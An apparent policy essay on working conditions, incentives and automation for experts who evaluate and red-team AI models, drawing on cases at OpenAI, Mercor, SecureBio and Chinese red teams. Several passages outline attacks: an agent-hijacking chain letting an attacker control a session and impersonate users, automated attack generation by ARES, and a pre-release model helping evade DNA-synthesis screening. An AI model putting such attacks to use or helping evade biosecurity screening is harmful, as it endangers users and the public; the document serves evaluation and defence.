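Epoch planned to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could check OpenAI's scores independently. This helps, but 50 problems can detect only a large discrepancy. If a model's true score is about 25%, the difference between its scores on the 250 shared problems and the 50 withheld ones has a standard error of

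√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Prior access would have to raise the score by about 13 points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was legitimate, and there is no evidence here that OpenAI broke its promise.

FrontierMath tests mathematical ability rather than dangerous knowledge, but a virologist might care even more than a mathematician about who owns an answer key. Nobody counted how many contributors would have refused had they known, but the dispute shows that experts can feel deceived by a project even if its pay, purpose and authorship satisfied them at the time. Epoch later had to contact contributors individually to address their concerns.

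### Dates, sealed records and naming the client

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Other projects should do the same. They can explain in a few lines who is paying, who will own the material, who can see it, and whether anyone may use it for training or for choosing between experimental models. A client with a good reason to stay anonymous can still let the project disclose that its client is an AI company. Experts who would object can then decline at the start, when a refusal does the least damage.

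A fixed publication date is better than open-ended approval. A contract could give the developer 90 days to correct errors and fix a vulnerability, after which the expert may publish unless the developer identifies a specific passage that would still help an attacker. The expert could then plan a job application around the date. Some biological details should never be published, but a biologist can often report the method of testing, the number of attempts and the success rate without those details. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a short form of this kind would also suit individual experts.

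A sealed record can protect an expert's claim to a finding that has to stay secret. The expert writes the report, adds a long random string and runs the whole text through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing a single letter would produce a different code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the text. The random string stops people from guessing the contents of a short report and testing their guess against the code. The expert lodges the code with a university or a public register, which records the date. If the report later becomes safe to release, anyone can run the same text, including the string, through the function and confirm that the report existed on that date.

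The code shows that a text existed, but not who wrote it or whether it was true, so the register should verify the author's identity. It should also count each person's entries, or someone could seal ten contradictory predictions and open only the correct one. Contracts like OpenAI's treat the assessor's own work as confidential, so the expert should get written permission before registering anything.

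A hiring committee cannot judge a scientist's work from a code. A young virologist may benefit more if two vetted scientists read the sealed report and write a letter about its quality that leaves out the findings. Reading it might take each of them half a day, and the developer could pay for that time as part of the project.

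## What support do experts need from the institutions around them?

A virologist with a fair fee, a helpful client and her name on the final report may still rush her work if her university gives her no time for testing and she has to do it late at night. Her employer, the developer, any platform that hires her and the government can all make the work easier or harder. The table lists what they can provide and what is likely to happen without it. Much of the last column is inference, because nobody seems to have compared similar groups of experts with and without each kind of support.

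| Support | Who can provide it | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time away from the main job | Employer, with money from the developer | Experts decline, or work when they are tired |
| A stable contract | Developer or platform | Experts rush, accept every task or leave for steadier work |
| Adequate access to the model | Developer | Experts miss flaws they had the skill to find |
| Enough time before release | Developer | Busy specialists can't take part, and fixes come too late |
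| Legal protection | Developer and lawmakers | Independent experts avoid or hide risky tests |
| Care for wellbeing | Whoever assigns the work | Experts leave, or stop reacting to harmful material |
| Managers who can act on findings | Developer | Experts soften their reports or stop making them |

### Time away from the main job

A developer could pay an expert's employer to release her for testing. Suppose a university spends $150,000 a year on a virologist who works 1,800 hours. A tenth of her time is 180 hours and costs $15,000, or about $83 an hour. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 earned more than that. The university could use the money to cover her teaching, and she could test models during working hours.

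The expert would earn nothing extra, so she might prefer a private fee. Her university would have to accept a confidential contract. The developer would also have to book her time months ahead, before it knew which model would be ready. It could reserve a fixed day each month and have her write questions or check old answer keys if there was no new model to test.

### Platform work at Mercor

Platforms offer developers the opposite arrangement, supplying many professionals at short notice while promising them little. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for the Verge and New York Magazine feature that told Katya's story (reposted on another website as *你可能會是下個目標*). Nearly all said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the pay and the time allowed for each task shrank.

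Workers usually didn't know who the client was. If they found out, their contracts forbade them to tell even their colleagues. Some were so afraid of breaking the rules that they invented codenames for the codenames, calling a project named Raven "Poe" in public forums. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down, because workers can't prove what they have done when they ask for more. The secrecy probably harms the data too, because a chemist who doesn't know what a grade is for can't tell which mistakes matter most to the client.

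Monitoring software called Insightful recorded everything Chris, a television producer, did on his computer. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time the software classed as unproductive. Chris began switching it off while he read instructions, and he worked unpaid when he ran over the target time, so his recorded hours were too low. If someone did the same while setting a human baseline for how long a task takes, the task would look shorter than it was.

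Another worker, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to defeat the model, and then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. Data companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring to count hours accurately and to catch this kind of cheating, since their clients are paying for human expertise. That is a fair reason to monitor people, but in this case the deadline gave her a motive to cheat and the monitoring software didn't stop her.

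Managers were often in their twenties and new to the work. When Chris's colleagues asked for guidance, they might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment", though poor judgement could get them removed from the project. In November 2025 Mercor ended a job tagging Instagram videos for Meta, which paid $21 an hour and had about 5,000 people in its chat workspace. Mercor then invited them to do the same job under another name for $16 an hour. The new workspace had no team leaders and no help channel.

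Some of this instability begins with the AI companies. A developer orders a batch of chemistry data, waits to see whether the data improve its model, and then changes the order, cancels it or tries another supplier. The data firms rarely get much warning, and they protect themselves by promising workers nothing. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Workers have filed three class actions accusing Mercor of wrongly treating them as independent contractors. According to one suit, a man accepted a project before learning that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. No court had ruled on the allegations in these suits when Dzieza wrote.

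These workers were producing training data, and many of them badly needed the money. Some did well, including a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. A virologist with a secure university post would be more likely to leave under such conditions, so a safety project run this way would probably lose its best-qualified people first and keep those with the fewest alternatives.

Developers can reduce this risk quite cheaply. Suppose a developer guarantees 20 experts 40 hours each at $100 an hour, and promises to pay half the fee for any hours it cancels. If it cancels the whole project, it owes $40,000. The experts can then plan around the work and don't have to take every task that appears at short notice.

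### Managers who want the red team to lose

Ren and colleagues' interviews with red teamers in China show that an organisation can get little from its red team even when the testers are willing to work. They recruited their 17 interviewees through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat and through referrals from other participants. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

Red teams tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testing also came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that started only after the software was finished, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch.

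An outsourced red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another red teamer and his colleagues found that they could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's design, and the furious leadership ordered the team to stop attacking. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, since regulators were unlikely to go after anyone but the worst.

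The study's one outside domain expert had a narrow job. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A manager also told the red team not to bother with attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed them. Those fixes go untested if everyone follows that advice.

Most of the companies gave red teamers no formal psychological support, and the testers looked after one another or kept quiet. One said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Yet a company building an AI therapist arranged for a counsellor to talk to users who became distressed while testing it, so such support is feasible.

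The e-commerce company dealt with distress by giving the work to different people. According to its engineer, one of only two women in the study, mostly men were checking AI-generated pornography when she arrived. A male colleague told her that the images had damaged his sex life, and a manager said that the work harmed men's health. The company gradually moved all of it to women. Ren and colleagues write that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes from one interviewee and is partly second-hand, since her colleague had resigned before she joined. But any manager who measures distress by counting complaints and resignations could make the same mistake, because those counts will fall if the work moves to people who are less free to complain, even though the harm continues.

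Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common such behaviour is, in China or elsewhere, and Ren and colleagues did not count the flaws that went unreported because of it. A visiting professor can also resist a manager's hint more easily than an intern can, but both depend on that manager to get anything fixed.

### Government testers at OpenAI

Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute had much better conditions at OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes what the company gave them. The partnerships reflect well on OpenAI and this is its own account, but the account is unusually specific.

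CAISI's team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and learned how it was built before attacking the released version. The team found two security flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

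If CAISI's testers had run out of time after their first analysis, they might have reported two harmless bugs. They also needed expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, which a single contractor may not have.

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular protections so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its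 automatic filters.

By contrast, SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days. In that time, an evaluator can measure what a model knows but has almost no chance to attack it again after a fix, which the institute's testers could do repeatedly.

Deep access makes findings harder to interpret, because real attackers don't have it. An outsider might take months to discover a flaw that testers find by reading the monitor's reasoning, or might never discover it. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker developing a general attack would have set off many warnings. OpenAI does not say how many of the reported problems it left unfixed.

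### Staff and time for long studies

Some questions about dangerous abilities take longer to answer than any developer is likely to delay a release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, though the results leaned in their favour.

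According to a METR (2026) post by someone who helped run the trial, the result surprised most domain experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. So the study was useful, but it came out in February 2026 and covered models from mid-2025, which newer ones had already replaced.

According to a summary of *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a post from the AI governance research institute GovAI, long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. The author proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether high benchmark scores go with better work at the laboratory bench. A developer can run a benchmark in the week before a release. If a new model scores about the same as one from the last trial, that trial's result probably still holds, but if it scores far higher, the developer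 has to decide without a trial. So it makes sense that the author also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use.

The author considers a shortage of skilled people, especially excellent operations staff, a bigger barrier to such trials than cost. The size of the work makes this plausible. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so with full attendance the staff would have supervised nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory work. Staff also have to schedule participants, keep them safe, supply their materials and stop the internet-only group from using AI. Even a well-funded company can't quickly hire an experienced team, because hardly any exist. GovAI's summary recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams.

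Larger trials would need even more staff. METR's post gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger benefit from AI that a future trial might find. Suppose that about half of the internet-only group completes some task. With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 76) ≈ 8 percentage points

so the trial would miss a true 15-point benefit about half the time. Halving the standard error would take about 600 participants. The error is smaller for tasks that very few people complete.

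Money is again a barrier when participants are specialists, as it was for the researcher who settled for law students instead of practising lawyers. In its summary, GovAI calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, and warns that trials of many critical threats will be substantially harder to design and run. The laboratory sessions in the novice trial came to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and few employers would release a senior biologist for that long.

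Good operations staff would also help ordinary expert projects. If 30 experts paid $150 an hour each lose four hours to broken logins, missing instructions and unanswered questions, the project wastes $18,000 and 120 hours of expert time, which it may be unable to replace even with more money.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

The experts a developer hires have permission to attack its model, but independent biologists and security researchers may not, and automatic monitoring can fail to distinguish their work from a criminal's. OpenAI expects its monitoring to flag someone developing an attack on its biological safeguards and eventually to ban the account. It switched off these bans for the UK institute, but an outsider with the same skills and no agreement could lose an account halfway through a test or face a legal claim for breaking the terms of use.

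A legal safe harbour is a promise, in a contract or statute, not to penalise people for actions that follow stated rules. For model testing, the rules might require testers to use only their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, report findings privately and wait an agreed time before publishing. In return, the developer would promise not to sue them and to restore any account its monitors suspended by mistake.

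A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. An attack like CAISI's could reach websites that belong to someone else, so permission from OpenAI alone would not fully protect an independent tester who tried it on a real user's accounts. Only legislation could cover that risk, and lawmakers would have to define good faith precisely enough for a court to recognise it.

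Malicious users could also claim later that they were doing research. Developers could require testers to register beforehand, but a developer that controls the register can exclude its critics. An independent body could keep the register instead and check that anyone asking detailed questions about pathogens works in a suitable laboratory. For the most dangerous biology, even registered testers should probably work only in a secure setting, since a safe harbour from lawsuits doesn't stop the model's answers from spreading.

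It is unclear how many experts avoid this work because of legal risk. Hired experts face less risk, but they still need written authorisation that names the model, the dates and the permitted methods. Their contracts should also state who pays for a lawyer if another company complains. Universities and hospitals will often want to see such terms before they let staff take part.

### Reserve pools and emergency hiring

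Governments cannot employ a specialist in every relevant field, so they need to bring some in temporarily. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a policy report on how the US government could recruit outside experts during an AI emergency, found that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. With these delays, an expert who applied on the day a developer offered a new model for testing would start work long after the model's release.

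Each of the three hiring routes that LawAI considers most promising has a drawback. The first lets the government split an expert's salary with their usual employer but excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the people the government needs. The second can bring in company staff, but they are not allowed to do work that regular government employees already do. The third allows a wider range of work but has no way to share salary costs, so the expert may have to take a large pay cut.

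Other rules further limit which experts a government can recruit. Many AI experts in America are not citizens and so cannot get the necessary clearances. Past drug use may disqualify or discourage others. People with shares or options in an AI company may have a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. These rules exist for good reasons. Without them, a government would get its experts faster but would have less reason to trust them.

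LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. Members would get their clearances in advance, train together and receive pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. A less demanding option is to pay experts a retainer under existing government contracts so they can start immediately.

Job protection matters because an employer may refuse to release experts in an emergency, when it needs them most. Separate on-call pools can also count the same people twice. If a country has 60 suitable virologists, and the government and the AI companies each have 40 of them on call, both would call at least 20 of the same people in a crisis.

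LawAI planned the corps for emergencies and mainly for AI security experts, so it would not automatically help with routine testing. But a government could add virologists and other specialists and use scheduled model evaluations as training exercises. Members would keep their skills current, and evaluators would get people who already had clearances. The exercises would have to be real work, because specialists who spend two days a year on a made-up drill may not renew their membership.

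### Staff posts and outside appointments

Permanent staff remember how the last model behaved and can check whether a fix still works on the next one. An outside expert hired for 20 hours has to learn the tools each time and may leave before anyone responds to their report. If learning the interface and the rubric takes ten hours, a 20-hour contract leaves ten hours for testing and a 100-hour contract leaves 90.

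Familiarity also has drawbacks. A university researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs from that angle and become less creative. Staff may also own shares in the company, and their manager may want the model released on time. Outsiders bring other habits of thought, but they aren't always fully independent. For example, the red teamer whose boss wanted the defenders to win worked for an outside firm.

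Government staff don't rely on the developer for their salaries. But the agreements that gave CAISI and the UK institute access to OpenAI's systems were voluntary, so a company that disliked their findings could give them less access next time. A legal right of access would remove the pressure to please the company, though cooperation might then become more formal than weekly meetings with the engineers.

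A developer can combine a few permanent specialists with outsiders on long, overlapping appointments. If it has six outside biologists and replaces two each year, each serves for three years, and four of the six will always remember the previous year's tests. The appointments should guarantee a minimum number of paid hours and should not depend on the manager responsible for releasing the model. The contract should also name someone more senior, with the power to delay the release, whom outsiders can contact if that manager doesn't respond to their findings.

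## Which parts of the work still need experts as models improve?

A developer that appoints outside biologists for three years has to guess what it will still need them for in the third year. Until recently, experts usually knew more about their subject than the models they tested. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, and also far outscored the median expert on SecureBio's other knowledge tests.

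Cybersecurity has changed just as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the hardest one without human help in every completed run, although the network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not give the same help.

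Kinniment and colleagues at METR found rapid gains in skills relevant to AI research. According to Faisal's summary of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times are estimates. Faisal also describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. On employees' real tasks, models succeeded 80% of the time only when the work took a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. So a model that beats specialists on a test may still be unable to take over much of their job.

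Stronger models make it harder to write good test questions. In the earlier example of prize questions, 5% of all drafts had wrong official answers, but among the drafts that models failed, the share was 25%. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound questions instead of 15%, that share rises to 71%, so most of the model's apparent failures are the question writers' mistakes.

Long technical answers cause similar trouble for graders. Suppose a model gets 95% of the steps in a laboratory protocol right, a biologist judges 90% of steps correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will rightly object to 4.5% of the steps (0.05 × 0.90) and wrongly object to 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10), so about two in three of her objections will be mistaken. Accepting all of them would make the protocol worse, but she also catches nine in ten of the model's errors. Someone therefore has to settle each objection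 by looking up a source, redoing a calculation or trying the step.

### What automated testers can take over

Repeating a known test is the easiest part of the work to automate. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts that PhD-level experts wrote and sorted into three groups: topics that models should restrict, topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio now runs the prompts regularly on models from ten developers. Over a month in autumn 2026, most scores barely moved, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Catching such a change by hand would mean sending the same prompts every week, which few virologists would agree to do.

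Rerunning the same tests also caught a problem before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Machines can keep rerunning such tests indefinitely, as long as experts replace prompts that are outdated or have leaked into training data.

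Routine grading is nearly as easy to hand over when the answers are clear. In a doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) tested a process in which language models extracted carbon emissions from company reports and non-experts checked the results. This substantially reduced the need for domain experts. In a separate study of satellite images, the model's statements of uncertainty helped identify which labels needed human attention. Both tasks had settled answers, which many judgements about biological risk lack.

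Confident mistakes are the main danger. Suppose a model grades 1,000 replies and an expert reviews the 100 lowest-confidence grades. If 2% of the other 900 grades are wrong, 18 errors remain. An expert who checks a random 45 of those 900 has only a 60% chance of finding at least one error. Projects will need larger checks and should repeat them for each new model, because an automated grader that worked well on last year's replies may misgrade this year's.

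### How ARES multiplies expert effort

Machines can also make the first attempts at an attack. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES), which the AI company Faculty developed with SecureBio. Clarke leads Faculty's AI safety work and invites readers to contact the company about using the tool, so this is a developer's account of its own product.

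An expert names a topic within biosecurity. ARES writes a batch of opening questions, and a second component acts as a red teamer in a conversation with the target model. A third scores each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the model's willingness to help, giving reasons and citations. The system then uses the highest-scoring conversations to write the next batch. The expert can sort the results by score and take over a conversation at any point.

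Seven SecureBio biologists tried ARES on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, in an order that varied between participants. They held a median of five conversations per session in the chat window, some as long as 50 messages, and generated hundreds with ARES. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but only the willingness score rose significantly for both models.

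The larger number of conversations could alone explain that. If a model gives dangerous help in 2% of conversations, five conversations have about a 10% chance of including an example, while 200 have a 98% chance. Finding more examples is useful, but it doesn't mean the model is more dangerous than it appeared in the chat sessions. Clarke accepts that the set-up may have raised some scores. The participants also worked for an organisation that had helped develop the tool.

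ARES leaves experts with a lot to read. Reading 200 conversations at three minutes each takes ten hours, which according to Clarke is sometimes all the time an expert gets for an entire field. Experts must therefore rely on the automatic scores to decide what to read, and participants had mixed trust in those scores. Feeding successful conversations back into the system may also produce many versions of one attack, and ARES does not yet measure how much of a subject it has covered.

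Participants still preferred to work by hand on creative attacks and those that depended on subtle points of biology. Clarke also leaves open whether ARES works against models with strong safeguards, the kind that exhaust human red teamers. But models are improving so quickly at cyberattacks that it would be risky to plan on creative attacks needing people for many years.

### What is harder to hand over

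METR has tested whether models can decide what is worth measuring, a skill close to choosing realistic threats, by asking them to design new evaluations for its own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Another year of similar progress could produce evaluations that METR would use, though there are too few judgement tasks to predict this with any confidence.

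Choosing a threat also depends on national security information that models may not have. AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre when it built its harder networks, and a more capable model won't replace such advice unless a government gives it the same secret information. Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, devoted a research paper, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, to the gap between tests and real danger.

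Setting standards may stay with people the longest, because it involves deciding what risks to accept. Somebody has to answer for a decision to keep a topic from students or allow it to verified researchers, even if a model could sort the BioTIER prompts into three groups, perhaps more consistently than a panel would. Standards also need interpretation. In some of the screening tests, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the user might apply the same help to a harmful sequence. Deciding whether such a reply counts as safe depends on policy as much as biology.

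Written tests also can't establish whether a plan would work in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to obtain a hypothetical biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet. But in an earlier laboratory pilot with eight people, Claude gave no visible advantage, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic calls its written trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

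The eight-week trial with 153 novices shows that a laboratory result can need a lot of expert interpretation. One task was to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank and then join them. Of the 77 people with AI models, 56 requested the correct fragments but only 12 finished the task. This 21% success rate made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks. Many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used fragments and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%.

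That figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the new analysis attributes more of the failures to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so the original result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now. A current model could probably have read the notebooks faster than the researchers did, but the harder part was suspecting that "requested the correct fragments" did not mean what it seemed to.

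Experts can also supply facts that no model has seen. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a given hypothesis. Graders don't have to know more than the model, because the experiment has already settled the answer. But 21 results is a small sample, and if each were scored as one yes-or-no question, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Each result also stops being useful for the test once it appears in a journal. Laboratories can keep producing new ones, so this need for experts should last until automated laboratories can run the experiments without them.

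Disputes without such an answer are harder. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks like this are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The same difficulty makes it hard to tell when a model is good enough to settle disagreements between chemists. Until we can tell, a project should ask the experts which observation would change their minds and, where it is safe, make that observation.

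### Less drudgery, but more machine output to check

Automating repetitive work should relieve some of what wears experts down. A biologist who doesn't have to read hundreds of harmless replies has more energy for the difficult ones, and an image filter can spare a tester the worst of some disturbing material. But automation can also remove the parts of the job that made it interesting.

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) warn that relying too heavily on automation could deprive red teamers of agency, meaning the ability to shape the work and make meaningful decisions. They also want tools to build testers' skills, not just increase the number of attacks. For example, new testers could train on increasingly severe material, and software could produce variations on an expert's prompt.

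The essay's main evidence is the history of content moderation. Social media companies automated much of it to cut costs, and pushed the remaining moderators to work faster without giving them more support. Many moderators quit and some sued. Automated systems also flagged harmless posts, which gave people more to review. The essay contains no new data on red teaming, and a virologist on a short contract has more choices than most moderators did. But its warning about skill seems plausible, because an expert who only reviews machine-made attacks gets little practice at inventing them, and a newcomer may never learn how.

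Working with AI may also reduce experts' motivation. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others (2025), in which people did better while working with AI but were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. The same could happen to a red teamer who uses ARES for a month and then has to attack a well-defended model by hand.

People who check machine output may also accept it too easily. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, crowd workers saw three supposedly AI-generated figures that were either all right or all wrong before the seven that counted. Seeing three errors first did not make workers better at spotting later ones, so planting a few mistakes at the start of a session may be a poor way to keep reviewers alert. Workers also spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so one could not tell from time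 logs who was deferring.

The workers may have missed many of the errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. On one table, the suggested figure was right, but workers needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. Too much trust in the AI would have led them to accept the figure. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without the AI's help. Workers who were sceptical of AI were still more accurate after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, although they also rejected more correct figures.

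Domain experts have the knowledge these workers lacked, so they should catch more of the errors that depend on it. They may still be tempted to defer to the model, and with better reason, because a model that outscores them on virology tests will often be right when they disagree with it. Two experts who see the same suggestion may also agree only because both accepted it, so their agreement would overstate the quality of their grades.

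The simplest precaution is to have experts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This conflicts with the design of ARES, in which experts use the machine's scores to find conversations worth reading. A project could still sort conversations by score but mix in some low-scoring ones, then hide every score until the expert has given their own. Panels should include some people who distrust AI, as long as someone checks their objections.

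### A few long-term experts or many short-term ones?

Automation strengthens the case for paying a few experts over several years. They learn how a tool like ARES goes wrong and can start at once when a new model arrives. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, which left time for a fix before the release on 17 November. A newly recruited panel would probably not work that fast. Zhang and colleagues report that content moderators built up specialist knowledge over time, for example of violence and terrorism, which helped them make better decisions.

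But a small group can share a blind spot, and more hours won't remove it. Suppose a developer wants an average rating, from 0 to 100, of how useful a model is to biologists. Experts' personal standards vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each hour's ratings add random error of 20 points. Three experts who work 100 hours each give an average with a standard error of

√(15² / 3 + 20² / 300) ≈ 8.7 points

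If 30 experts have ten hours each and spend half of that learning the rubric, only 150 hours of rating remain, but the error falls to

√(15² / 30 + 20² / 150) ≈ 3.2 points

Many short contracts are better for human baselines and for opinions about usefulness, because these should represent a profession. They also bring in narrow specialists whom no developer could keep busy all year. They are a poor way to attack a safeguard that takes 40 hours to understand, because none of the 30 contractors would spend that long on it.

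Another advantage of short-term experts used to be that 30 people would try more kinds of attack than three. Automated tools reduce that advantage to the extent that they actually search widely. Long-term experts who read machine-generated conversations every day may gradually come to see whatever those conversations emphasize as what matters, and they may not notice the change.

Developers should probably spend most of the money for attacks and standards on a small permanent group, and most of the money for baselines and ratings on short contracts. They could also pay a few newcomers each year to attack a model by hand for a week before seeing what the permanent staff or automated tools have found. If the newcomers find a kind of flaw that both missed, developers should widen their automated search and give outsiders more of the work.
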